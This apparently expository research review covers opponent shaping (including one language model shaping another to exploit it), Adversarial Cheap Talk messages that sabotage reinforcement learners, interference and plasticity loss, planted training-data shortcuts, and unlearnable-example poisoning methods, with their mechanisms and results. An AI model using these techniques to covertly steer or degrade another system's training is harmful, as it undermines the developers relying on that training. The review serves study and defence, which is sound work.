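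A more important difference between ACT and these games is that a shaper's moves change the learner's rewards, which the adversary in a Cheap Talk MDP cannot do. Even a tabular learner can therefore be shaped. Lee and colleagues developed a method called DUOS, which trains a network to decide how an agent should change its policy after each match. They tested it against a learner that stores a separate number for each of the five situations in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both players started out cooperating about half the time. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When they replayed the games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS had shaped the learner by changing its own policy over time. Because this learner has no shared parameters through which an update for one situation could affect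 the others, success in such games is not evidence for the kind of influence that ACT depends on.

The methods also differ in when they need information about the learner. The table below adds ACT's requirements to the comparison by Lee and colleagues.

| Method | Needed in preparation | Needed when it meets the learner |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Nothing | The learner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule |
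| M-FOS | Many trials with learners | The learner's policy in simple games, or both players' rewards in a larger one |
| SHAPER | Many trials with learners | Its own history of play |
| DUOS | Practice opponents whose policies are known | Its own payoffs and the moves it observes |
| ACT | A simulator, the learner's algorithm and reward, and millions of runs | The state, from which it computes the message |

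Later methods need less information at the point of use because they obtain more of it beforehand. This is also why ACT can look minimal during the attack. For DUOS, there is some evidence of how it performs when use differs from practice. In the tournaments, the ordinary learner learned faster than any DUOS had met in practice, yet DUOS still had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma. A rule trained on that game also transferred to Chicken, a game in which each player prefers that the other swerve, but it scored 1.81 per round against 2.11 for a rule trained on Chicken itself. In Coin Game, a larger grid game, DUOS learned nothing beyond an ordinary learning rule.

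Other recent work tries to make shaping practical in bigger settings. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method that changes only the advantage in PPO, by adding a term that multiplies how well things have recently gone for the agent by how much an action benefits the others. This makes the agent more likely to help the others when it has done well and to hurt them when it has done badly. Lee and colleagues left this method out of their tournaments because it did not pass their reproduction tests. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) instead use a learned model of play to simulate 15 rounds ahead before choosing a move.

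Garcia Segura and colleagues applied opponent shaping to language models by training two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to play repeated games with one-word moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection and each earned 1 per round. When the researchers replaced one learner with a shaper that updated only after five episodes, the shaper earned 3.96 and the remaining learner 0.10. The shaper cut its own cooperation sharply at first, held it steady for a while so that the learner kept cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. But in a modified game where the shaper earned most from mutual cooperation, shaping raised the learner's reward from 1 to 2.86.

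The shaper also received more information than an ordinary learner: a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred. To check whether this explained its success, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave counts to one of two ordinary learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still earned 1. In Chicken, the learner with counts seemed to benefit, earning 2.60 against the other's 1.38, but the players' initial habits already favoured it. When the other learner used different words for its moves, which changed those habits, the learner with counts earned 1 and the other 3. The extra information was therefore not enough to produce shaping. However, the control does not fully isolate the effect of the training method, because the ordinary learner's counts restarted with every episode, while the shaper's ran through the whole trial.

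## Slowing or speeding up learning

The simplest aim for an ACT adversary is to lower or raise the reward the learner earns during training. A task with two states and one message shows how the same channel can do both.

### Two states and one message

In a two-state example, state A has a true value of +1 and state B has a true value of −1. Each state has its own feature, as in a table, so A's feature vector is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). All weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The adversary appends one number as a third feature.

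If the adversary sends 2 in both states, A's features become (1, 0, 2) and B's become (0, 1, 2). The inner product of A's features with themselves is 5, and with B's features it is 4. The learner first corrects A, where the error is 1. A's value rises by 0.1 × 1 × 5 = 0.5, and B's value rises by 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4, although it should fall. If the adversary instead sends 2 in A and −2 in B, the inner product of A's and B's features is −4, so the same correction lowers B's value by 0.4, as it should.

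The table below gives the values of A and B, in that order. The last two rows start again from weights of 0.

| | No message | 2 in both states | 2 in A, −2 in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update on A | 0.10, 0 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.50, −0.40 |
| Then one update on B | 0.10, −0.10 | −0.06, −0.30 | 0.74, −0.70 |
| Updates on A until its error is gone | 1, 0 | 1, 0.80 | 1, −0.80 |
| Then updates on B until its error is gone | 1, −1 | −0.44, −1 | 1.16, −1 |

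With a message of 2 in both states, the update on B undoes the progress on A and leaves A's value slightly below where it started. But B's value moves further than it would without messages, so the total squared error is about the same (1.61 against 1.62). The damage is much greater when the learner spends a long time in one state before moving to the other. If it alternates between the states in such long stretches, both errors fall below 0.1 only after 14 stretches, compared with 2 without messages. Reinforcement learners often get long runs of similar observations, so they are vulnerable to this.

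The hostile message doesn't delay a learner that corrects both states at once. The errors start at +1 at A and −1 at B. With 2 in both states, A's value changes by a × (5 − 4) = a, where a is the step size, the same as without messages. If both errors were +1, A's value would change by a × (5 + 4) = 9a. The numbers 1 and 9 are the eigenvalues of the table of inner products, and each gives the speed at which one pattern of errors shrinks. Opposite errors, which this learner has to remove, shrink at the slower speed of 1. At a step size of 0.1, it needs 44 updates to bring the errors down to 1% of their original size, with or without the message.

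The helpful messages swap the two speeds. Opposite errors now shrink at speed 9, so each update cuts them by nine-tenths, and two updates are enough.

The eigenvalues also limit the step size, a. Each update multiplies an error pattern by 1 − a × its eigenvalue, so errors grow if a is more than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The largest stable step is 2 without messages and 2/9 with either kind of message. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to neural networks, using the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, called the sharpness.

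Without messages, a designer could choose a step size of 1 and finish learning in a single update, so the helpful messages provide no benefit here that a better step size couldn't. The hostile message slows learning even at the best step size for removing both patterns of error, which is then 0.2 and removes only a fifth of the error per update.

This exact hostile message would fail against the learners that Lu and colleagues trained. Their version of PPO normalises observations, usually by subtracting each input's average and dividing by its spread, which would turn a constant message into 0. With more states, an adversary can avoid this by sending 1 in one pair of states with opposite targets and −1 in another such pair. The average message is then 0, so subtracting it changes nothing, and learning in one state of a pair still pushes the learner's output in the other away from its target.

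### What the messages did to real learners

Lu and colleagues compared four conditions: an ally, an adversary, a message network with random parameters, and a channel that always sent zeros. The search scored the first two by the learner's average reward over the whole training run, so an ally can score well by speeding up early learning, even if the final policy is no better.

The tasks were the pole task (Cartpole), Pendulum, Reacher and MinAtar's simplified version of the video game Breakout. In Pendulum, the learner has to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there.

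| Task | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the message | Updates in a training run | Passes over each batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 2 | 32 | 16 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 2 | 128 | 16 |
| Reacher | 10 | 4 | 256 | 10 |
| Breakout | 400 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 |

Learners with the ally learned faster, and learners with the hostile adversary did far worse than those in the two comparison conditions. Lu and colleagues present these results as training curves, without a table of scores, so the exact size of the effects is hard to tell.

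Videos on the project page show some effects of the hostile messages. The Cartpole learner seemed able to balance the pole but often ran into the edge of the track before reaching the 200 steps that give the maximum score. The Pendulum learner kept the rod spinning, and the Reacher arm spun around instead of heading for its target. With the ally, learners completed all three tasks.

The ten learners behind each curve all faced the same adversary, so the error bars show how much learners vary, but not how much the result of the search varies. Another search might have found stronger or weaker messages. This matters most for Breakout, where the listed settings (128 message functions in each of 256 rounds) allow about 33,000 training runs, compared with over 8 million for Cartpole. A longer search there might have found messages with a larger effect.

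In another experiment, the adversary could add its numbers to the whole observation instead of appending them as a message. It then did far more harm than it could with appended messages, because it could make different states look alike and so change which policy was best.

#### Random messages and larger channels

In Pendulum, learners that received random messages did better than learners that received zeros. Adding a channel gives the network more inputs, which changes its random starting weights, so Lu and colleagues also trained learners with no channel. These did about as well as the learners that received zeros, so the gain came from the content of the random messages.

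They do not explain the gain. A random network may supply nonlinear combinations of the state that a small learner would otherwise have to learn itself. The policy network in Pendulum was the smallest of the four, with one hidden layer of 32 units. In this task, the ally should be judged against random messages, since beating zeros evidently requires no search.

Letting the hostile adversary send more numbers made little difference in Cartpole. Lu and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit to how much harm it can do there. But Cartpole is a small task, so this is weak evidence about whether sending more numbers would matter in larger tasks.

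The ally also did better than a channel that carried the action scores of a policy trained in advance, even though those scores show what a competent policy would do. One possible explanation is that the search favours messages the learner can quickly put to use, and action scores may take longer to exploit. Another is that PPO also learns to estimate values, and action scores carry little information about how good a state is. An ally can send messages that help with both choosing actions and estimating values. Lu and colleagues did not examine which explanation is right.

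### Evidence of interference

Lu and colleagues suspected that hostile messages caused learning in one part of an episode to damage what the learner had learned about another part. To check this in Cartpole, they took each learner's experience from before the learner converged and divided it into ten groups by time step within the episode. They then computed the update each group would produce by itself and compared the directions of these updates.

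The measure used was the cosine, the inner product of two updates divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Updates from early and late time steps conflicted when the messages were hostile and were positively correlated when the messages came from the ally. Similarly, in the two-state example, the cosine between the updates for A and B at the start of training is −0.8 with the hostile message, 0 without messages and 0.8 with the helpful messages.

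#### Interference without an adversary

The method came from Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020). In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, they also tested directly whether interference holds learners back. In their Memento experiment, they trained an agent until its score stopped improving, then copied its network. The copy began every episode where the original had got stuck. Because the two networks learned separately, the copy could learn about the rest of the game without damaging the original's ability to reach that point.

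In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms and obstacles, the original agent got stuck at a score of about 6,600, while the copy reached up to 14,500. Lack of exploration does not explain the difference, because the original's stored experience already included situations beyond the point where it got stuck. Fedus and colleagues then repeated the experiment across the Atari games with DQN and Rainbow, a more elaborate relative of DQN.

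| Change | Median improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Rainbow, separate copy from one starting point | 25.0% |
| Rainbow, separate copy from several starting points | 11.9% |
| DQN, separate copy from one starting point | 17% |
| Rainbow, trained for twice as long | 3.3% |
| Rainbow, with twice the network capacity | 7.4% |

A caption in the paper's appendix contradicts the last figure, listing no median improvement from doubling the network's capacity. Either way, more training and a bigger network helped much less than separating the two parts of the game.

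The 25% figure is probably too high an estimate of how much interference hurts performance. A copy that always starts from one position, chosen because the original had scored well there, has an easier job than an agent that must play the whole game. When the copy started from several positions, the gain was only about half as large. But it improved in more of the games, so the effect does not depend on one lucky position.

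Fedus and colleagues also divided games into segments by score and measured how training on one segment changed the errors in others. In Pong, where the copy had not improved on the original, training on one segment generally reduced errors everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. In Breakout, training on later segments made predictions about earlier ones worse, more than the reverse. Signs of interference were strongest in the games where separating the networks had helped.

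Interference can be severe even when the observation clearly distinguishes the situations. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* describes a DQN learner that trained in one room and then moved to a second, where the best route ran in the opposite direction. The observation included the room number, so the learner could have treated the rooms separately, but its performance in the first room still collapsed. A linear learner with separate features for each room forgot nothing. A learner in a Cheap Talk MDP also still sees the full state, but this experiment suggests that this offers little protection against interference.

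#### Why the cosines do not settle the cause

The Atari results make interference a plausible explanation for the harm caused by hostile messages, but they do not confirm it, because Fedus and colleagues studied value-based learners without an adversary. The only evidence about the messages themselves is the cosines in Cartpole.

A negative cosine does not have to slow learning. In the two-state example, the hostile message gives a cosine of −0.8, yet a learner that corrects both states together learns as fast as it would without messages. PPO also combines experience from many time steps in each update, so some of the conflict between early and late steps may slow its learning only a little.

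Poor performance could also cause the negative cosines. A learner that keeps dropping the pole visits very different states at the start and end of an episode, while one that balances it visits similar states throughout. Early and late updates might therefore conflict because the learner is doing badly for some other reason.

*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* compares two ways to reduce interference in Cartpole and in Acrobot, a task in which the learner swings up a two-part arm. Directly rewarding the network for aligning its gradients was less effective than training it to keep its errors low after several further updates. Across hundreds of agents, those with more interference tended to lose more of their performance, but the correlation was loose enough to suggest that other factors were involved.

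Researchers also interpret gradient measures differently. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that whether an update interferes depends on the objective. Lu and colleagues treat a positive cosine as a sign that an update helps. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) uses the inner product between tasks' gradients to measure interference in language models trained on several tasks. It associates conflict in supervised fine-tuning with a cosine that stays positive. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) treats a cosine near zero between a language model's gradients for reasoning and for tool use as a sign of trouble. The cosine compares the directions of two updates, and judging whether those directions are harmful requires further assumptions.

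*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) compares gradient interference in agent training before and after a sudden rise in the randomness of the agent's behaviour. Before the rise, interference was strongest for attempts that went worse than expected. Afterwards, this pattern weakened or partly reversed. Many things change at once during such an event, so the timing alone does not identify the cause.

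A more direct test would reduce interference in the learner while leaving the messages unchanged. For example, one network could handle the early part of each episode and another the late part, as in the Memento experiment. If hostile messages then lost most of their effect, interference would be the likely cause. Lu and colleagues did not run such a test.

### Other possible causes

Proposition 1 implies that the harm must come from the learner's function approximation. Conflict between early and late time steps is one possible cause, but neural networks can also fail in several other ways that a tabular learner cannot.

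#### Loss of plasticity

Networks often become worse at learning new things as training goes on, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause is still unknown, and Grieco and colleagues note that most proposed explanations have counter-examples.

Hostile messages might speed up the loss of plasticity, even within the 32 updates that the Cartpole learners make. The familiar collapses of PPO occur over millions of steps, but Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that plasticity fell most sharply at the beginning of training. They trained simulated robots with SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, and added noise to what the robots observed. They measured plasticity as the share of its error that a network could remove on an artificial task in a fixed number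 of steps.

Plasticity did not explain all of the learners' failures. With strong noise, the unmodified learner's value estimates for a four-legged robot grew out of control, and Bordne and Biedenkapp regard this instability as the main problem in the hardest settings. On the easiest task, noise left the networks more plastic on average, and the more plastic learners did slightly worse. A scrambled message might affect a learner somewhat as noise does, but the comparison is loose because the noise in these experiments corrupted the observation itself, while a message leaves the original numbers intact.

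The Memento experiment gives some evidence against loss of plasticity in Atari. If the original Rainbow network had become unable to learn, a copy with the same weights should also have been stuck. Such copies made progress and did slightly better than networks that started with random weights, although with DQN the random weights did slightly better. Limited capacity is not a convincing explanation either, because doubling the network helped little. In Cartpole and Acrobot, networks with larger hidden layers tended to have more interference.

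Grieco and colleagues warn that one cause can easily be mistaken for another. When actions are continuous, PPO usually draws them from a normal distribution, whose spread σ determines how much the learner explores. They prove that, under some conditions, as σ shrinks, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpness at least in proportion to 1/σ². Halving σ would cut the largest stable step size to about a quarter. Measurements in a robot-arm task agreed with this.

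Grieco and colleagues then studied a four-legged robot on ground whose slipperiness changes every 2 million steps. Ordinary PPO collapses in this task, but a penalty on large weights combined with a change to the optimiser prevents the collapse. They recorded how σ changed with this remedy, then imposed the same schedule on ordinary PPO, and the rewards were comparable. The remedy's benefit could therefore have come from continued exploration rather than healthier weights.

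In Pendulum and Reacher, where actions are continuous, hostile messages could do harm by making σ shrink too early. Lu and colleagues do not report σ, so their results cannot rule this out. Early shrinking would not explain the results in Cartpole or Breakout, where learners choose from a short list of actions and so have no σ.

Interference and loss of plasticity may be parts of the same process. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied churn, the change that training on one batch causes in a network's outputs for other data. They found that as networks lost plasticity, churn became worse and the rank of the neural tangent kernel fell. This kernel is the table of inner products between gradients, and corresponds to the table with eigenvalues 1 and 9 in the two-state example. A lower rank means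 the network has fewer independent ways to change its outputs. Reducing churn helped to prevent the fall in rank, so an adversary that increases interference might also reduce plasticity.

#### Early experience and poor strategies

Primacy bias is the tendency to overfit to early experience in a way that hinders later learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that it may result from loss of plasticity, while other researchers attribute it to value estimates that diverge early. PPO discards each batch after using it, so it has no replay buffer for old experience to dominate, as it can in SAC. But a Cartpole learner trains on each batch 16 times, and its first batches come from an almost untrained policy. Messages that encourage overfitting to those batches could have a lasting effect.

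The behaviour on the project page suggests another possibility. Lu and colleagues remark that the learners with hostile messages seem to have found strategies that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. Spinning the pendulum fits this description if the learner would have to do worse for a while before learning to stop the rod at the top. Interference could still play a part, by pushing the learner towards this strategy in the first place.

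Replacing the hostile messages with zeros partway through training could separate a trap from continuing interference. Quick recovery would suggest that the messages had been disrupting the learner's updates. If the learner kept spinning the rod, it would probably be in a trap or have lost plasticity, and restarting it with fresh weights could help distinguish those two. Until someone tries this, interference is the best-supported explanation, mainly because of the Atari experiments, but the cause may differ from task to task.

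### Help and dependence

A learner that improves with the help of the ally's message may come to need it. Image recognition researchers have developed two other kinds of deliberately helpful input, and only one of them requires the help to continue.

Inputs can be designed to help a model, either after training or during it. An "unadversarial example" is an object carrying a pattern that makes it easier for a trained vision model to recognise, for instance in fog. The model doesn't change, so the benefit lasts only while the pattern is on the object. Distilled training data is a small set of artificial images, optimised so that a network trained on them learns much of what it would have learned from a far larger set. These images are needed only during training, and the finished network works on ordinary photographs.

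An ally's messages shape the learner during training, like distilled data, but the trained policy also takes them as input and can depend on them heavily. In the two-state example with messages of 2 and −2, training that starts from weights of 0 ends with weights of 1/9 and −1/9 on the states' own features and 4/9 on the message. A's value is then correct, at 1/9 + 2 × 4/9 = 1, but eight-ninths of it comes from the message. If the ally stops sending messages, A's value drops to about 0.11 and B's rises to about −0.11.

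The signs are still correct, so the learner can still tell the better state from the worse one, but it has lost most of what it had learned about their values. If training continued without messages at the same step size, the learner would start from roughly where an unaided learner is after its first update.

When the hostile message is 2 in both states, training ends with weights of 1 and −1 on the states' own features and 0 on the message. The learner may take longer to reach these weights, but removing the message afterwards does not harm its performance. In this simple case, only the helpful message leaves the learner dependent on the sender.

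An ally might guide a neural network early in training towards features of the real state that remain useful after the messages stop, in which case the network would keep much of its advantage. Lu and colleagues did not test what happens when the ally's messages stop, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would remain. Replacing the messages with zeros after training would show how much performance drops immediately. Continuing to train the network with zeros, and comparing it with a learner that never had an ally, would show whether the early help saved any training time.

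## Shortcuts planted in training data

A learner that depends on an ally's message does well while the message keeps arriving, so the dependence does not show in its training results. An image classifier can develop a similar hidden dependence without an ally. For example, it may recognise cows by the grass around them and then fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. Grass is then a shortcut, a feature that is easy to learn and fits the training data but fails where the intended feature, the animal's appearance, would succeed.

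Interference makes the learner worse on the inputs it is training on, whereas a shortcut lets training succeed and makes the learner fail later, on inputs where the shortcut and the intended feature imply different outputs. The hostile messages in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* kept rewards low during training, so shortcuts are not an obvious explanation for their effect. Shortcuts matter more for an adversary that wants training to look normal.

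### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature by two quantities. Predictivity is the probability that the feature alone gives the right label in the training data. Availability is how easily the model can extract the feature from the input. A feature is more available if its values are larger, it appears in more of the input numbers, or recovering it takes fewer nonlinear steps. The paper calls the intended feature the core feature.

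A linear learner shows how predictiveness and availability compete. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and the core feature always equals the label. The shortcut is +3 or −3, which makes it more available than the core feature, but its sign matches the label in only 90% of the training examples, which makes it less predictive. The learner starts with weights of 0 and averages each update over all the examples, with a step size of 0.1.

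The first update raises the core weight to 0.1 and the shortcut weight to 0.24. For a label of +1, the output is then 0.1 + 3 × 0.24 = 0.82 if the shortcut is right and 0.1 − 3 × 0.24 = −0.62 if it is wrong, so the learner follows the shortcut and classifies 90% of the examples correctly. It needs 16 updates to get the other 10% right, because the remaining error shrinks at the much slower rate set by the smaller eigenvalue (0.34, compared with 9.66). With unlimited training, the core weight reaches 1 and the shortcut weight reaches 0.

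If the shortcut had been right in every training example, no example would have reduced the learner's reliance on it. The weights would have settled at 0.1 and 0.3, with nine-tenths of the output coming from the shortcut. Reversing the shortcut's sign after training would have changed an output of 1 to −0.8.

#### Nonlinear networks

Exceptions in the training data are enough to keep this linear learner from relying on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues tested whether the same is true of neural networks. They generated 3,200 training examples from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, and spread each number across 100 inputs. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut's was equal or lower. They scaled up the shortcut's contribution to the inputs to make it more available.

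The two features were correlated, so even the best possible classifier relied partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues tested each trained model on 900 combinations of the two features and measured how much more closely its decisions followed the shortcut than the core feature. They then subtracted the same measure for the best possible classifier to get the shortcut bias, which ranges from −1 to 1.

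When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, with a bias of 0.53 in one illustrated case. Linear models had little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more.

Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer. It uses a feature's amplification, a, and the distance of each class's average from zero in standard deviations, μ. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 (μ = 1.28), the network is more sensitive to a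 shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 (μ = 1.04) when the shortcut's amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the core feature. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.6 needs about 5 times the amplification. The rule predicts the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its strength, because the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative.

Size can make an object or background in a photograph more available to a learner. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network, to tell two kinds of bird apart. When they kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell sharply, far more than the best classifier's would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy.

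#### When learners pick up shortcuts

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) tracked what networks learned while training on coloured digits, with colour as the shortcut. As in the linear example, the networks learned colour quickly and the digits only later. They relied more on colour when the images contained random noise, and less when the batches were smaller. Li, Gai and Zhang also prove that training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the core feature. The proof assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, which may not hold in practice.

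Li and colleagues define shortcuts so broadly that, if a task has a core feature, every classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut. Under this definition, saying that a model learned a shortcut explains little unless we can also identify the feature it relies on. Planted shortcuts are useful for research because the experimenter knows which feature was planted.

### Unlearnable examples

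A photographer who wants to publish pictures without letting companies train on them can add a faint pattern to each one, too weak for people to notice. A network trained on these pictures does well in training but badly on clean photographs. Researchers call such pictures unlearnable examples. They also call the method an availability attack because it makes the data unavailable for learning, which is a different sense of "availability" from the one above. The photographer is technically an adversary, although many people would sympathise with the aim.

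One method makes patterns called error-minimising noise by alternately training a stand-in network briefly and adjusting each picture's pattern to reduce that network's error. After many rounds the error is close to zero, so training does little to make a new learner use anything else in the picture. Other methods use patterns that increase a trained network's error, or search directly for patterns that make a network trained on them fail on clean images.

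In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for something that the results of these methods had in common, since their objectives look opposed. They took the patterns that the attacks had added to pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each pattern its picture's label and trained a linear classifier on the patterns alone. The classifier fitted 100% of the patterns from four attacks and 91.5% of those from a fifth, compared with 49.9% of the clean pictures. The patterns were almost linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of pixel values was nearly enough to tell the classes apart.

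This could have been a side effect, so Yu and colleagues made separable patterns without using a network or looking at the images. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around that corner, and turned each number into an 8 × 8 pixel patch. They scaled the result down and added it to the images. ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 13.5% accuracy on clean test images, close to the 10% expected from guessing. It reached 94.7% when trained on clean images and 19.9% with error-minimising noise. Making the synthetic patterns took less than 3 seconds, compared with almost an hour for error-minimising noise.

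The patches were necessary, because when Yu and colleagues assigned a separate random number to every pixel, ordinary random cropping and flipping during training kept test accuracy high. To be useful to an adversary, a shortcut must therefore be separable and also survive the learner's own processing.

#### A method that uses only linear classifiers

If separability is what matters, a deep stand-in network should be unnecessary. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested this with a method called PIL, which first trains a linear classifier on the clean pictures. It then adjusts each picture's pattern, and aims to let the classifier predict the label from the pattern alone while leaving little evidence of the label in what remains of the picture. No pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

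Making the patterns for CIFAR-10 took about 41 seconds, while one earlier method took 15 hours. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images.

| Data set | Contents | Trained on clean images | Trained on PIL images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | House numbers, 10 digits | 95.6% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | 92.1% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 classes | 72.7% | 2.1% |
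| Part of ImageNet | Larger photographs, 100 classes | 66.0% | 2.3% |

Liu and colleagues also tested directly whether the networks follow the patterns. They added patterns from the training set to randomly chosen test images, so that a picture of a dog might carry the pattern for ships. The trained network gave the pattern's label 96.4% of the time. This is stronger evidence for a shortcut than low accuracy, which could also mean that the network had learned nothing.

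#### Evidence against the shortcut account

The same test is evidence that shortcuts do not explain every method. The figure was only 18.0% for networks trained with REM, a version of error-minimising noise designed to withstand stronger training methods. These networks also did badly on clean images, but they had not learned a simple link between pattern and label that carried over to other pictures.

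*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) disputes two common beliefs. It constructs patterns that make data unlearnable without being linearly separable, which shows that separability, though sufficient, is not necessary. It also finds that networks trained on unlearnable data can learn useful features even when the shortcut determines their answers, and that reweighting those features can produce high test accuracy.

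Liu and colleagues propose a broader explanation, that the patterns make deep networks behave more like linear models. They measure this indirectly, by how much accuracy drops when a one-step attack alters the test images. With half the training images perturbed, all eight methods they tested made this drop larger. But a network can be vulnerable to such an attack for reasons other than linearity, so a larger drop doesn't establish that the network has become more linear.

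### Mixing in clean data

Most unlearnable examples fail to protect a picture's surroundings: if a company has enough clean pictures of the same kind, the perturbed ones do almost no damage. Liu and colleagues explain this with the inner products of gradients. Suppose that a share p of the training data is perturbed. Let g_c be the average gradient on the clean data and g_u the average on the perturbed data. One small update with step size a changes the loss on the clean data by about

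−a·g_c·[p·g_u + (1 − p)·g_c]

Liu and colleagues found that the two gradients were nearly at right angles, so g_c·g_u is almost zero and the change in clean loss is about −a(1 − p) times the squared length of g_c. With half the data perturbed, each update reduces the clean loss about half as much as it would if all the data were clean. The perturbed images neither help nor hinder learning from the clean ones, unlike in interference, where the inner product is negative.

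Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, set out to make examples that still do harm in a mixture. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier:

average of [1 − (probability of the most likely label, given the input)]

If an input has label A with probability 0.7 and label B with probability 0.3, even the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time for that input. Zhang and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the labels of similar pictures, using a trained network to measure similarity. They then change each picture, within the same limit of 8, to raise the estimated error, which in effect moves pictures closer to those of other classes.

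The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Method | All images perturbed | Half perturbed, half clean | Clean half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise, tested by Yu and colleagues | 19.9% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| Synthetic patterns, Yu and colleagues | 13.5% | 92.9% | 92.4% |
| PIL, Liu and colleagues | 12.8% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| Bayes error, Zhang and colleagues | 28.1% | 69.7% | 91.2% |

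In the first three rows, adding the perturbed half to the clean half slightly improves accuracy. With the Bayes-error method, it lowers accuracy by more than 21 percentage points, although this method is the weakest of the four when all the images are perturbed. The Bayes-error examples damage what the learner would have learned from clean images, so they act more like interference than a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues did not report the inner products that would confirm this.

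The word "provably" in the paper's title overstates what the proof shows. The proof guarantees that the estimated Bayes error does not fall, but the estimate depends on one network's measure of which pictures are similar, and people can still recognise the pictures. The estimate for CIFAR-10 rose from 5.7% to 24.5%, which would still allow about 75% accuracy on the perturbed images and does not explain an accuracy of 28.1% on clean ones.

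#### How long the protection lasts

A learner can also remove the shortcut by processing the images. Converting them to greyscale raised accuracy with error-minimising noise to 89.2%, the same as for clean greyscale images, but accuracy with PIL was only 17.0%. Heavy JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, raised accuracy with PIL to 76.7%, compared with 83.9% for clean images compressed the same way.

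Adversarial training works against both of the newer methods. It trains the network on images that an algorithm keeps altering to increase the network's error, which makes faint patterns unreliable. Accuracy rose to up to 83.4% with PIL, 3 points below that of a network trained the same way on clean images, and to 74.5% with the Bayes-error method. Liu and colleagues count the extra computation as a practical victory for the person protecting the data, though it would be a small one against a company with a large computing budget.

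### Shortcuts that reinforcement learners find by themselves

Reinforcement learners also pick up shortcuts, often ones that nobody planted. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained learners on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the character earns reward by moving right. The policy depended heavily on the timer in the corner and on background objects such as clouds, because these change as the character advances. A learner that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

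Observational overfitting is this kind of failure. The learner relies on details of how the task looks, while the rules of the task stay the same. Song and colleagues study it by taking one MDP and creating many levels that differ only in what the learner observes. Each observation consists of two lists of numbers computed from the state. The function that computes the first list is the same in every level, but the function for the second list changes from level to level. Within one level, the second list is like the message in a Cheap Talk MDP, except that its function is chosen at random instead of by an adversary.

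In a linear control task, the first list had 100 numbers and the second had 1,000. With only one training level, a policy can rely on either list or a mixture of the two, and all these policies perform equally well on that level. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent leaves the policy partly reliant on the second list. In the full task, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the second list's length.

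In Cartpole, by contrast, Lu and colleagues found that letting the hostile adversary send more numbers made little difference. The two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured how badly learners did with a fixed message function, while Song and colleagues measured what happened when the function changed. A longer message may barely slow the learner down but still make it more dependent on the sender.

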